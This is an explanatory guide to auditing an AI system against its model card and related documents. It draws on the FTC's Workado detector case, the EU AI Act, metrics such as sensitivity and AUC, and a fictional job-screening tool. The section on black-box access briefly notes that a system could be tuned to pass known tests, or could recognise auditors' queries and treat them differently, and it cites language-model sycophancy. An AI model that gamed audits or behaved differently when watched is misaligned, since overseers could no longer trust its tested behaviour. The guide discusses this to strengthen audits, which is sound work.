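# Auditing a single AI system against its model documentation: what can be verified about performance and intended use

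## What model cards, system cards and audits are

Organisations that build or sell AI systems publish documents about them, which typically cover what the system is for, how well it did in tests, what data went into it and where it tends to fail. The common forms are the model card, the system card, the technical file and the instructions for use, though an advertisement or a published study can make the same sort of statement. An audit against documentation checks whether everything the developer or operator has written about one AI system is true. Auditors check each claim separately, where a claim is a single statement that evidence could confirm or contradict. Claims can concern performance, which is how well the system does its job, or intended use, which covers the purpose, users, affected people and conditions that the developer had in mind.

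### One detector and one number

Workado, an Arizona company, sold access to an online tool called the AI Content Detector. Customers pasted in text, and the tool classified it as written by a person or by a program such as ChatGPT. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy and told customers that the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, investigated the source of the accuracy figure Workado advertised. According to the FTC's *Complaint* of August 2025, Workado had neither built nor trained the model inside its tool. Sivesind and Winje, students in Norway, had done that for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They made the model, RoBERTa-academic-detector, publicly available online. On the project's public page, *Machine-generated text-detection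 by fine-tuning of language models*, they report an accuracy of 98.2% on research abstracts, close to the figure Workado advertised. They also posted results for other kinds of writing, where the FTC found that the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and that it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The students' page seems to have described their model accurately. Workado applied a real result for academic abstracts to a product for marketers and, the FTC alleges, never tested whether it held for the text those customers submit. The FTC's final order bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado settled and, under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, neither admits nor denies the allegations.

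The students' published results were enough for the FTC to show that the claim lacked support, and its complaint does not rely on its own testing or a reading of Workado's code. The results did not show how accurate the tool was on marketing copy, and the complaint contains no measurement of that.

### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, here a text into a verdict. An AI system is the model together with the software, settings, data sources and interface through which people use it. The students made a model, and Workado sold a system built around it. The system coloured each sentence of a customer's text red, orange or green, showed a remark when the cursor passed over a suspicious sentence, and offered rewrites to paying subscribers. None of these features was part of the students' model, and some could easily change the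 results. The students had measured the model on abstracts, for instance, and judging a single sentence is a different task.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering before it can take anyone anywhere. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, also distinguishes models from systems. Under Recital 97 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission therefore counts AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, as AI systems, because they typically contain a general-purpose model and have some form of interface.

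The line between a model and a system is not always this clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that even the word "model" is a poor fit for today's large language models, since they are not obviously models *of* anything. The paper also notes that the dispute over definitions has legal consequences, because laws such as the AI Act try to give model providers and system providers different duties. An auditor can leave the dispute unresolved and ask, for each figure in the documents, whether it was measured on the model or the system.

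### From model card to system card

Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues set out the model card in a conference paper of January 2019, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, later summarised the recommended contents. As the NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) has it, a card gives:

- basic information about the model
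- "on-label" uses, which the developer intends, and "off-label" uses, which the developer does not intend but can predict
- performance on relevant measures, depending on factors such as the group affected, the instruments and the deployment environment
- descriptions of the training data and the evaluation data
- ethical considerations, caveats and recommendations

The third item is the most useful to an auditor. Workado got into trouble because its advertisement repeated a figure from the students' page without stating the deployment environment it applied to.

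Developers adopted the format, and many cite the 2019 paper, but they choose what to include. The NTIA compared several cards of the time. Meta's card for its language model LLaMA broke down the training data by source, to the half percentage point. For LLaMA 2, the company mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, its training method and how its dataset was built. The NTIA worried that readers of such documents cannot distinguish "obfuscation from unknowns", because they can't tell whether the developer is hiding something or nobody measured it. An auditor should record the gap without guessing at the reason.

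System cards were developed because a model is different from the system that uses it. Meta, which introduced its version in February 2022, argued that products often chain several models together and that a separate card for each model does not describe the whole product. It gave the example of an image classifier, which one product may use to flag harmful pictures and another to pick posts a user might like, so the same model, with the same card, serves two different purposes.

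The term "system card" has since come to cover different kinds of document. In 2025 Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards for their leading language models, covering capabilities and limits, safety tests, deliberate attacks on the model and evaluations by outside groups. Meta had 22 system cards written for general readers, most of them about how Facebook and Instagram rank content. Microsoft published much the same information under the name "Transparency Notes", and Google mostly kept to model cards with separate safety documents. An auditor can therefore learn very little about a document's contents from its title.

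The frontier companies' cards also lack detail on specific uses, because they cover a general-purpose product and focus on its hazards. If a hospital buys a tool that summarises discharge letters and runs on one of these models, the model's card is unlikely to contain any figure for that task. Any such figure will be in the documents of the firm that built the tool, so those are the documents to audit.

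### What EU law requires instead

Developers not covered by any statute decide what to put in a card. The AI Act prescribes documents for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and public services. It makes the "provider" responsible for them, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A company in Workado's position could not shift this responsibility to the students.

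The provider writes the technical file mainly for regulators. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, which go well beyond a model card. The provider must state the system's version and intended purpose, describe its general logic and what it optimises for, and explain how the software components feed into each other. The provider must also report the expected accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on whom deployers will use the system, and explain why the chosen performance measures are appropriate. The file must include the test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons", and describe the changes the provider has made over the system's life. With a complete file, an auditor can trace a headline figure to a specific test, the data used, the date and the person who signed the report.

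The instructions for use go to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. *Article 13* requires them to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the intended purpose and the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect. Because the instructions must be correct, a wrong accuracy figure in them is a breach of the Act.

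Providers of general-purpose models must give firms that build on these models documents describing which tasks the model is for and what kinds of system it can go into, as the European Commission's *Annex XII* page sets out. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the consolidated text in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

Two of the Act's definitions affect how an auditor uses these documents. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends for the system, including the setting and conditions of use. The provider can specify that use in the instructions, the technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials and statements", so a careless claim in a brochure still counts even if the technical file is careful. "Performance" is "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended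 purpose", so a score can't be read as performance until the intended purpose has been specified. Workado's 98.3% would not count as the performance of a detector for marketing copy, because it came from a test of something else.

Most of these high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The rules for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply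 by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

The amendments did not change the definitions of intended purpose and performance. Small and medium-sized companies could already supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form, and the amendments extend this option to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category. Auditors can expect less detailed files from all of these companies. Until the new dates arrive, an auditor who asks for an Annex IV file may find that none exists and have to rely on model cards, manuals, contracts and marketing pages instead.

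### Who carries out audits

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) defines an audit, following a recent book on the subject, as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that concern an AI system. Developers also evaluate their systems rigorously, so rigor alone doesn't distinguish an audit from a developer's own evaluation.

An audit differs from a developer's evaluation in where it starts and who does it. A developer evaluates a model to find out how good it is, often in order to decide what to fix next, and chooses the test, the data and the pass mark. An auditor starts from a claim already made in writing, and that claim determines the test. If the claim is that the model is accurate on blog posts, the auditor needs to test it on blog posts. An auditor is also someone who did not build the system. When a product team checks its own work,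 Diakopoulos suggests calling it "evaluation" or "assurance" instead.

Auditors can still be employees. Many companies have internal audit teams that stand apart from the people who make the product. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, credit such teams with catching problems in code and training data before release. They add that companies rarely share the results with outsiders, and that outsiders tend not to find them credible. (How much independence an auditor needs is a matter for the weighing of evidence.)

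Some external auditors are firms that the developer or operator hires. Others are "notified bodies", independent organisations that EU member states designate to examine high-risk systems and their technical documentation in certain cases. Regulators also investigate on behalf of the public, as the FTC did with Workado. An audit by a public authority with legal powers is an inspection. The EU's 2026 amendments give such powers to the Commission's AI Office for the systems it supervises. The EU also lets the office appoint independent experts and auditors to help.

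National audit offices, which check how governments spend money and run their programmes, can examine the systems that ministries and agencies use. Buyers have an interest in testing the performance they pay for, and a purchase contract can give them the right to do so. Researchers, journalists and civil society groups usually work from outside with whatever they can obtain. Verma and colleagues cite the best-known example, the news organisation ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a score that US courts used to predict whether defendants would offend again. ProPublica reported bias against defendants of colour. These auditors differ greatly in what they can compel a company to show them, which limits what each can conclude.

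### The measures that documents use

Developers report performance using a few standard measures, and confusing one with another can mislead readers as badly as a false number. For example, when the FTC announced its settlement with Workado, it said the company's AI detector had an *accuracy* of 53% on general-purpose content. According to the complaint, the accuracy was 74.5%, and 53.2% was the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught.

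A made-up test with similar numbers shows how both can be right. A detector receives 200 texts, half by AI and half by people:

| | Flagged as AI | Passed as human |
|---|---|---|
| 100 texts by AI | 53 | 47 |
| 100 texts by people | 4 | 96 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the system gets right. Here that is 53 plus 96 out of 200, or 74.5%.

*Sensitivity* is the share of actual positives that the system catches. In this example, the positives are the AI-written texts, and the system catches 53 out of 100, or 53%. Machine-learning papers and the students' page call this measure *recall*.

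*Specificity* is the share of true negatives that the system correctly leaves alone: 96 of the 100 human texts, or 96%.

The FTC's head of consumer protection compared the product to a coin toss, which is about right for the AI-written texts but not for the human ones. The detector flagged four human texts, where a coin would have flagged around 50. If the students' real test was half human writing, and both of the FTC's figures came from it, the model's specificity was about 96% there too. Most of its errors were missed AI texts, not human texts wrongly flagged. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often the detector flags human writing, which matters to a student accused of cheating, or how often it misses AI text, which matters to a marketer trying to avoid detection.

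Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If the same detector checks 1,000 texts, of which AI wrote only 100, it catches 53 of those and passes 864 of the 900 human texts. Its accuracy rises to 91.7%, although the detector itself is no better. A tool that passed every text would score 90%. The detector's positive results also become far less reliable, because people wrote 36 of the 89 texts it flags. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use to an auditor who doesn't know the mix of cases.

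Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no, and somebody sets a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The *area under the curve* (AUC) summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate, which is one minus specificity. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For example, if three AI texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two human texts score 0.5 and 0.3, the AI text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one AI text and one human text, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC covers every threshold, a developer can report a high AUC for a system that performs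 poorly at the threshold its operator has chosen.

*Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. If a hospital's risk score gives 200 patients a 10% chance of developing an infection and the score is well calibrated, about 20 will develop one. If 40 do, the actual risk was twice what the score predicted. The AUC would not reveal this error, because it depends only on how the score ranks patients, and halving every patient's score leaves the ranking unchanged. Calibration matters most where staff read the score as a probability and act on it.

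A *confidence interval* shows how far a result might be off because the test used only a sample of cases. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated samples, captures the true value 95% of the time. For a proportion p measured on n independent cases, a common approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 53 catches out of 100, the interval runs from about 43% to 63%, so the detector could be worse than a coin flip or clearly better. With 530 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to 50% to 56%.

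The students tested the model on about 3,000 abstracts, so their 98.2% result has an interval of roughly 97.7% to 98.7%. Workado's 98.3% falls within that range. But the interval accounts only for chance in which abstracts they sampled. On non-academic text, the same model scored 74.5% at best. Testing ten times as many abstracts would have narrowed the interval without bringing it closer to that figure.

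## Choosing what to inspect and turning the documents into testable claims

Before testing anything, an auditor has to decide which system to inspect, which documents count, and which of their statements could be proved wrong by evidence. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". With AI documentation, much of that process is rewriting statements so that they can be tested. Vendors write cards and brochures to inform or persuade buyers, and few of the sentences specify what result would count as a pass.

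Suppose a city council uses Tamarind, a fictional tool that screens job applications. Applicants upload a CV and a covering letter. Tamarind converts the files to text, scores each application from 0 to 100 and marks those scoring 60 or more "proceed". A language model then writes a three-sentence summary, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. The vendor has published a model card for version 2.3, and the council wants to know whether the card is accurate.

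An auditor can scope this job in five steps:

1. Name the system, its version and the organisation that runs it.
2. Draw the boundary around the model, settings, data sources, interface and human decision, and note anything left outside.
3. Collect every document that makes claims about the system.
4. Record which documents are missing, and the reason given.
5. Choose the claims that matter most to the people affected, and word them so that evidence could contradict them.

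### The version and the boundary

"Tamarind 2.3" probably doesn't identify the system precisely enough to audit. The vendor could replace the language model behind the summaries without changing the version number, and the council can change the threshold at any time. The auditor should therefore list each part that can change separately (the file converter, the scoring model, the language model and its instructions, the threshold) with its own version or date.

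Galdon Clavell (2023), in *Checklist for AI Auditing*, suggests looking for a name or code, a version and a creation date. She also asks whether a digital signature covers the whole software package, which would reveal any later change, and whether the version history records the parameters used in training.

Her method for drawing the boundary adds a third layer, the *process*, to the model and the system. The process runs from when a piece of work arrives to the decision and how people use it. For Tamarind, it starts when an applicant uploads a CV and ends with an interview or a rejection letter.

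The connections between these parts deserve as much attention as the parts. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 publications on AI audits that cover more than the model. It sorts the connections by what they link and illustrates each type with a hospital example. Sending patient records to a diagnostic model may introduce formatting errors, a fault between components. Doctors may work the model's recommendations into their triage badly, a fault between the system and its surroundings. A commercial language model that summarises records for a separate risk model may pass on its mistakes, a fault between systems.

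Tamarind could fail in similar ways. The converter might drop the right-hand column of a two-column CV, or busy recruiters might read the summary and never open the application.

Drawing the boundary early also stops the auditor from treating a measurement of the model as a measurement of the whole system. Davis and colleagues criticise researchers who set out to audit *systems* for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only the models, with metrics such as sensitivity. If Tamarind's vendor measured its scoring model on clean text, the auditor should record the result as a claim about the model.

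### The documents, including the missing ones

Besides the model card, Tamarind's auditor would want the instructions for use, the test report behind the card's figures, the release notes, the contract, the sales brochure and any published study. The auditor would also want the council's own documents. If its careers page promises applicants that a person reads every application, that is a claim about the system, and the vendor may not know about it. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024), which describes a procedure that researchers tried in two organisations, adds previous audit reports to what an auditor should look up while planning.

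Galdon Clavell provides a table for this step. The inspector marks each document as available, with a link or details; not available, with a written justification; or not applicable. Her list includes data protection impact assessments, data-sharing agreements, ethics approvals, transparency reports, academic papers and public code repositories. The justification column is worth keeping even in a small audit. A test report may be missing because the test was never run or because the report is confidential, and in the second case the auditor can ask to see it.

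### Two published procedures

Galdon Clavell wrote her checklist for the expert programme of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The views in it are hers and not necessarily the board's.

The checklist begins with a model card. In the checklist, this term covers a form that the auditor works with during the audit, as well as a document that a developer publishes. The form has fields for the system's version, owner and suppliers, its intended purposes, the human roles, the training data, the variables behind decisions, the performance metrics and how people can challenge a result. The auditor uses the card to see what needs further questions, drafts the system map from it, and gives the map to the development team to complete and validate.

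After that come the detailed questions. Several are useful for checking documentation:

- Have the developers documented the intended purpose in both quantitative and qualitative terms?
- Have they defined thresholds for interpreting the results?
- Have they named contexts in which they do not recommend the component?
- Do they know the rates of false positives and false negatives?

Many of the other questions concern compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. Whether a company has a data retention schedule or a data protection officer may matter a great deal to a regulator, but it has little bearing on whether Tamarind's card is accurate. Galdon Clavell is mainly concerned with harm, especially bias. For an inspector who doesn't have time for everything, her minimum is to define the protected groups, test the outputs, examine the training data and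 apply fairness metrics.

The other procedure comes from an audit catalogue that the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published in 2020 and updated in 2023. The catalogue accompanies a white paper, and auditors can use an assistance tool to build a questionnaire for each audit, according to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* page by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof. The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) lists the problems the five offices had in mind. Developers often optimise particular numeric metrics and neglect other requirements. The officials who own a model may never tell the developers their needs. Agencies that lack the skills to build a model buy one without understanding how to maintain it.

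These are largely management problems, and the offices treat them that way. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a summary by Beckstrom, the Norwegian office's chief data scientist, argues that auditing a system's development has much in common with auditing any other project. An auditor can begin by asking whether the agency had a clear goal and whether anyone can maintain the model after the consultants leave. The auditor can then move to technical checks, such as whether the developers used the same data to build the model and to verify its performance, which would probably inflate the results.

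The Norwegian office later combined questions from the catalogue with a framework that the Netherlands Court of Audit had used on nine government algorithms. The result, Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, groups the questions under governance, privacy, equal treatment, transparency, and robustness and security. For a system bought from a supplier, auditors look at procurement and customisation instead of design and development, and ask which performance metrics the agency obtained from the supplier. They rate each answer low (0), medium (0.5) or high (1), and turn the ratings into a percentage for each principle. An agency with two highs, a medium and a low on a principle would get 62.5%.

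That percentage is a reasonable way to compare how well agencies manage their systems, but a poor guide to whether a document is true. An agency could rate "high" for documenting its performance metrics even if one of the figures is wrong. Riksrevisjonen also asks whether a system has met its objectives and achieved its purpose. For Tamarind, that question would cover everything from the scoring model's error rate to whether the council now hires better staff, so an auditor would have to split it up.

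The two procedures differ mainly in where they start. Galdon Clavell starts from one system and follows it to the people it affects, while the audit offices start from the organisation and look at how it set goals, managed data and kept control. This difference is narrowing because the NAO's *AI auditing tool*, a newer catalogue that the five offices produced with Brazil's audit office, covers evaluation before deployment, change control and monitoring in live operation.

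An auditor checking a model card would do well to start with Galdon Clavell's card and map, which identify what the claims are about, and then use the audit offices' questions to find the records behind each figure. Both sets of questions are mostly about whether something is documented, so the auditor still has to turn the documents' sentences into claims that a test could contradict.

### From "highly accurate" to a claim

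Tamarind's model card opens with the sentence "Tamarind is highly accurate at screening applications." To test this claim, the auditor needs a metric, a population, a threshold, a version and a tolerance.

The choice of metric matters most here. Further down, the card reports that Tamarind agreed with experienced recruiters on 91% of applications. According to the test report, the vendor used 4,000 applications, of which the recruiters had invited 600 to interview, so Tamarind and the recruiters disagreed on 360. If the recruiters had invited all 360 of those applicants, Tamarind turned away 60% of the good candidates. If they had invited none of them, it turned away no good candidates. The 91% is therefore compatible with a sensitivity (the share of good candidates Tamarind accepts) anywhere from 40% to 100%, and sensitivity is what a qualified applicant cares about. Benbouzid and colleagues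 count more than 20 ways to measure the quality of a machine-learning system, many of which contradict each other, so a test loses most of its value if the auditor lets the vendor pick the metric afterwards.

The population is the set of cases the claim covers. The vendor tested Tamarind on applications for office jobs at private companies, and the card describes it as a tool for office and administrative jobs. The council also hires lifeguards and social workers. Testing Tamarind on lifeguard applications could show that the council is using it outside its intended use, but could not contradict a claim about office jobs.

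The vendor recommends a threshold of 60. If the council has set it at 70, fewer applicants proceed, and some of those excluded will be good candidates. The auditor can test the vendor's claim at 60 and the council's practice at 70, but should keep the two results separate. The claim must also state the version, because a good result for version 2.3 does not show that a card written for 2.2 is accurate.

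Suppose the auditor asks the vendor what "highly accurate" means, and the vendor replies in writing. The claim could then read: "At a threshold of 60, Tamarind 2.3 marks 'proceed' on 90% of the council's office-job applications that experienced recruiters would select for interview."

What remains is the tolerance, which is how far below 90% the true rate can be before the auditor calls the claim wrong. The auditor and the council should fix it before anyone sees results. Say they choose three points, which puts the line at 87%, and the auditor collects 400 applications that recruiters would invite. The approximate 95% confidence intervals then give three possible verdicts:

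| Marked "proceed" | Rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 364 of 400 | 91% | 88% to 94% | Supported: all of it is above 87% |
| 350 of 400 | 87.5% | 84% to 91% | Undecided: it straddles 87% |
| 330 of 400 | 82.5% | 79% to 86% | Contradicted: all of it is below 87% |

If the vendor refuses to explain what it meant, the auditor can still test a reasonable reading, but has to present it as the auditor's own. A sensitivity of 60% would be worth reporting to the council, but it would not strictly show that the vendor's sentence was false, because the vendor never committed to a number. The verdict on the original sentence would be "too vague to test". Auditors should publish those verdicts beside the others, because otherwise a vendor could do best by writing nothing specific.

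Even a precise claim can rest on a bad standard. If the recruiters have poor judgement, a tool that agrees with them 91% of the time copies their mistakes. Benbouzid and colleagues warn that checking a system against its developers' own definition of quality cannot expose blind spots in the design. They favour asking developers to give a structured argument for why the system is good enough to use, so that the auditor can challenge its assumptions as well as its figures. For Tamarind, one assumption would be that the recruiters' past choices were good.

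### Sorting Tamarind's card

After splitting the card into single statements, the auditor works out what evidence each one would need. Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish information that developers disclose, such as model cards, from evidence that auditors gather through access, such as by sending queries or examining a database. An auditor who has only disclosed information must rely on the developers having recorded it correctly, while one with access can check it. Because auditors can have more or less access, and no evidence could test some statements, it helps to sort claims into four kinds.

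| Sentence in the card | Kind of claim | Evidence to seek |
|---|---|---|
| "The same application always receives the same score." | Testable from outside | Repeated submissions of identical files |
| "Summaries mention only qualifications that the applicant has stated." | Testable from outside | Summaries of applications whose contents the auditor knows |
| "Tamarind agrees with experienced recruiters on 91% of applications." | Testable from outside | New applications that recruiters judge without seeing the score |
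| "The score does not use age, sex or postcode." | Testable only with inside access | The list of inputs and the code that prepares them |
| "Version 2.3 has the same scoring model as version 2.2." | Testable only with inside access | The parameter files of both versions |
| "We trained the scoring model on 120,000 applications to 14 employers, from 2019 to 2023." | Supportable only by records | Data inventories, contracts and training logs |
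| "A recruiter reviews every application before rejection." | Supportable only by records | The council's logs and written procedures |
| "Tamarind is highly accurate at screening applications." | Too vague to test | None until someone supplies the missing terms |
| "Tamarind treats all candidates fairly." | Too vague to test | None until someone defines fairness and the groups to compare |

Some of these sentences belong to more than one kind. The 91% figure is a claim that the vendor ran a test and got this result, but it also implies that a buyer can expect the same. The auditor can check the first claim against records, or rerun the test if the vendor kept the applications. Only new applications can test the second. Workado went wrong by advertising a past test result as what customers could expect.

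An auditor can partly test the sentence about postcodes from outside by submitting two applications that differ only in the postcode. If the scores differ, and identical files reliably get identical scores, the sentence is false. If the scores match, the postcode might still affect other applications, so the auditor needs to see the code to be sure. Even if the sentence is true, the system may be unfair. Riksrevisjonen warns that leaving protected characteristics out of the data is not enough to make a system fair, because other variables can correlate with them. For instance, a gap in employment may be a partial proxy for sex.

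Evidence for claims about past events is the hardest to improve. Reading the scoring model's parameters is unlikely to show which 14 employers supplied the applications. The auditor can check whether the contracts, inventories and logs agree with one another, but the vendor made most of them and had an interest in what they show. The council's logs can show that a recruiter opened an application for four seconds, but not whether she considered it.

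### Which claims, and how many

A model card can easily contain 50 claims, and few auditors have the budget to check them all. Benbouzid and colleagues narrow the claims down by dividing a system's life into four steps (defining the task, managing the data, managing the model, deploying it) and assessing the risks at each. They draw their questions from a self-assessment list that the European Commission published for developers.

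A simpler way to rank the claims is to ask who would be harmed if each one were false, how many people that would be, and whether they would notice. For Tamarind, the claims about agreement with recruiters and human review come first, because if they were false, hundreds of applicants might wrongly lose a chance of a job without ever seeing their scores. A claim that the tool processes an application in under two seconds can wait, since the council would soon notice if it were false. Recruiters and applicants can help rank the claims because they may know about problems the documents omit. The vendor should not rank them alone, because it knows which claims will pass.

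Deciding how broad the audit should be is harder. A narrow audit of one claim, at one threshold, on one kind of job can give a firm answer that another auditor could reproduce, but it can also miss the failure that matters. Suppose the vendor tested its scoring model on clean text, and an auditor repeats that test and confirms the 91% figure. If the converter drops half of every two-column CV, the council is still rejecting good candidates even though the figure is correct.

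Davis and colleagues argue for a broad scope using the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They cite analyses that blame both an update to the control software, which Boeing deployed without adequate review, and pilots' lack of training in countering the resulting errors. Checking each component separately could have missed both problems. They also cite a finding that over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

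However, nearly two-thirds of the 58 publications in their review propose a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one, so there is little evidence yet on how well wide audits work. Together, the publications name 33 different qualities to assess. Each publication names seven on average, and one lists 18. An auditor who tries to cover 18 qualities on a small budget will probably only read policies about most of them.

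A sensible compromise is to map the whole process but test only a few claims that matter, each at the level where it applies. Davis and colleagues describe matching the test to the level as a condition of aerospace audits, where system-level faults call for system-level tests. For Tamarind, that means submitting real CV files through the upload page, in the formats applicants use, and following some of them through to the recruiter's decision. A few dozen files would be too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but they could well reveal a broken converter. The auditor then states in the report which parts of the process were not tested.

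### When documents conflict or are silent

A vendor's documents often come from different departments and years. Tamarind's model card might limit the tool to office jobs while the brochure offers it "for every role". The auditor should copy both sentences into the file, with their dates, authors and intended readers, and check whether they describe the same version, because both may be true if they describe different ones.

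If the statements conflict, the auditor asks the vendor in writing which one it stands by. Whatever the vendor answers, the auditor should report the conflict as a finding and, if the budget allows, test the broader claim as well. A council may have bought Tamarind because of the brochure, and under the AI Act's definition, promotional material helps determine the intended purpose. If the auditor tested only the more cautious claim, the vendor could advertise broader uses than it has to defend.

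Omissions need different treatment because they contain no claim that could be false. Suppose the card has no figures for applicants writing in a second language. The auditor first checks whether a law, a contract or the council's own policy required them. If so, the omission fails to meet that requirement, whatever the figures would have been. If not, it is only a gap, and the auditor can ask the vendor whether it has any results.

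The auditor may also decide that the gap is too important to leave untested. For such cases, Benbouzid and colleagues allow auditors to design custom tests when the developers' own testing seems to have missed something, though they note that these tests can make audits harder to compare. A custom test is still worth running if second-language applicants make up a third of the council's candidates, but the result belongs in a separate part of the report. If Tamarind rejects twice as many good applicants from this group, the council has found a serious problem with the system, but the vendor has not made a false statement about it.

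## Getting access and confirming that the tested system is the documented one

After listing the claims to check, Tamarind's auditor has to ask the vendor and the council for access, and they may not give much. The auditor could get only a login to the upload page. The system behind that page may also differ from the one the model card describes, in which case even careful tests provide no evidence about the card's claims.

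### What each kind of access can settle

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With *white-box* access, the auditor can also inspect the model's inner workings, such as its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. *Grey-box* access lies in between. For example, the auditor might see the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next word. *Outside-the-box* access covers background material such as documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

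An audit of documents needs a slightly different division, because a vendor that refuses to show its code may not object to sharing a log.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can settle about Tamarind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit applications and read the scores | How often it accepts good candidates | Kinds of application that nobody tried |
| Logs | Read records of real applications and recruiters' actions | Which threshold the council used last month | Anything the system did not record |
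| Documents and staff | Read test reports and question the engineers | What the vendor says it tested, and how | Whether the reports are accurate |
| Code and parameters | Read the program and run it | Whether the score uses a postcode | Whether other inputs stand in for the postcode |
| Training and test data | Look for overlaps and rerun the vendor's test | Whether the vendor tested on applications it had trained on | How well it does on new applications |

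Auditors can easily overlook logs, which show how Tamarind treated the files applicants actually sent, including odd ones that an auditor making up test submissions would never invent. Logs are limited, though, because the operator decides what to record and how long to keep it.

An auditor may also need access from more than one company because, as Diakopoulos points out, firms deploying AI systems may rely on models from other developers. If Tamarind's vendor rents the language model behind its summaries, it doesn't have that model's parameters and can't show them to anyone.

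### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a system is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so queries can reveal failures but can't rule out others. The auditor also can't examine the system's parts separately, for example to check whether a filter is blocking bad outputs that the model still produces. A developer who knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

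One of their examples is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and check whether the answers change with the user's politics. With white-box access, the auditor could also train a classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is less likely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. This is better evidence than conversations alone, although Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are still imperfect.

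*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works on any type of model, carries fewer risks than stronger access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage disappears if a provider can recognise an auditor's queries and treat them differently.

Which side is right depends on the claim. Tamarind's sensitivity is a property of its outputs, so the best way to measure it is to run the system, and reading the parameters would add little. An auditor can confirm the claim about postcodes only by reading the code. Much of Casper and colleagues' case concerns rare and dangerous failures, where missing one example matters a great deal. Their case is less convincing for average error rates.

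Developers have objected to deeper access on two grounds, the first being that it is unnecessary. While lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable for error rates, but model cards also contain claims about inputs, training data and versions.

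The other objection, secrecy, is more serious. A leaked model could cost the developer its trade secrets and might help people who want to misuse it. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need to take the model away:

- The developer can keep the model on its own servers and run the auditor's programs there. The auditor can also write tests on a mock model and mock data, which the developer then runs on the real ones.
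- The auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency has over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in much the same way.
- Contracts and law can impose confidentiality and independence, as they do in financial auditing.

Some requests that look harmless could let an auditor reconstruct the parameters, so Casper and colleagues want a procedure for developers to contest particular requests. They concede that nobody has yet built a remote interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure enough. But they note that a developer's employees already know its secrets, and that competitors regularly try to recruit them. For a company like Tamarind's vendor, letting an auditor spend an afternoon in its office, working on a laptop that stays there, is a small risk.

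The audit report should state what access the auditor had. A finding of "no problems" after a week of queries is much weaker than the same finding from someone who also read the code and the test data.

### What EU inspectors can demand

A hired auditor has only the access that the contract provides, so a buyer should negotiate that access before signing. Public authorities can require access, but the AI Act generally lets them see code or parameters only if the documents and data prove insufficient.

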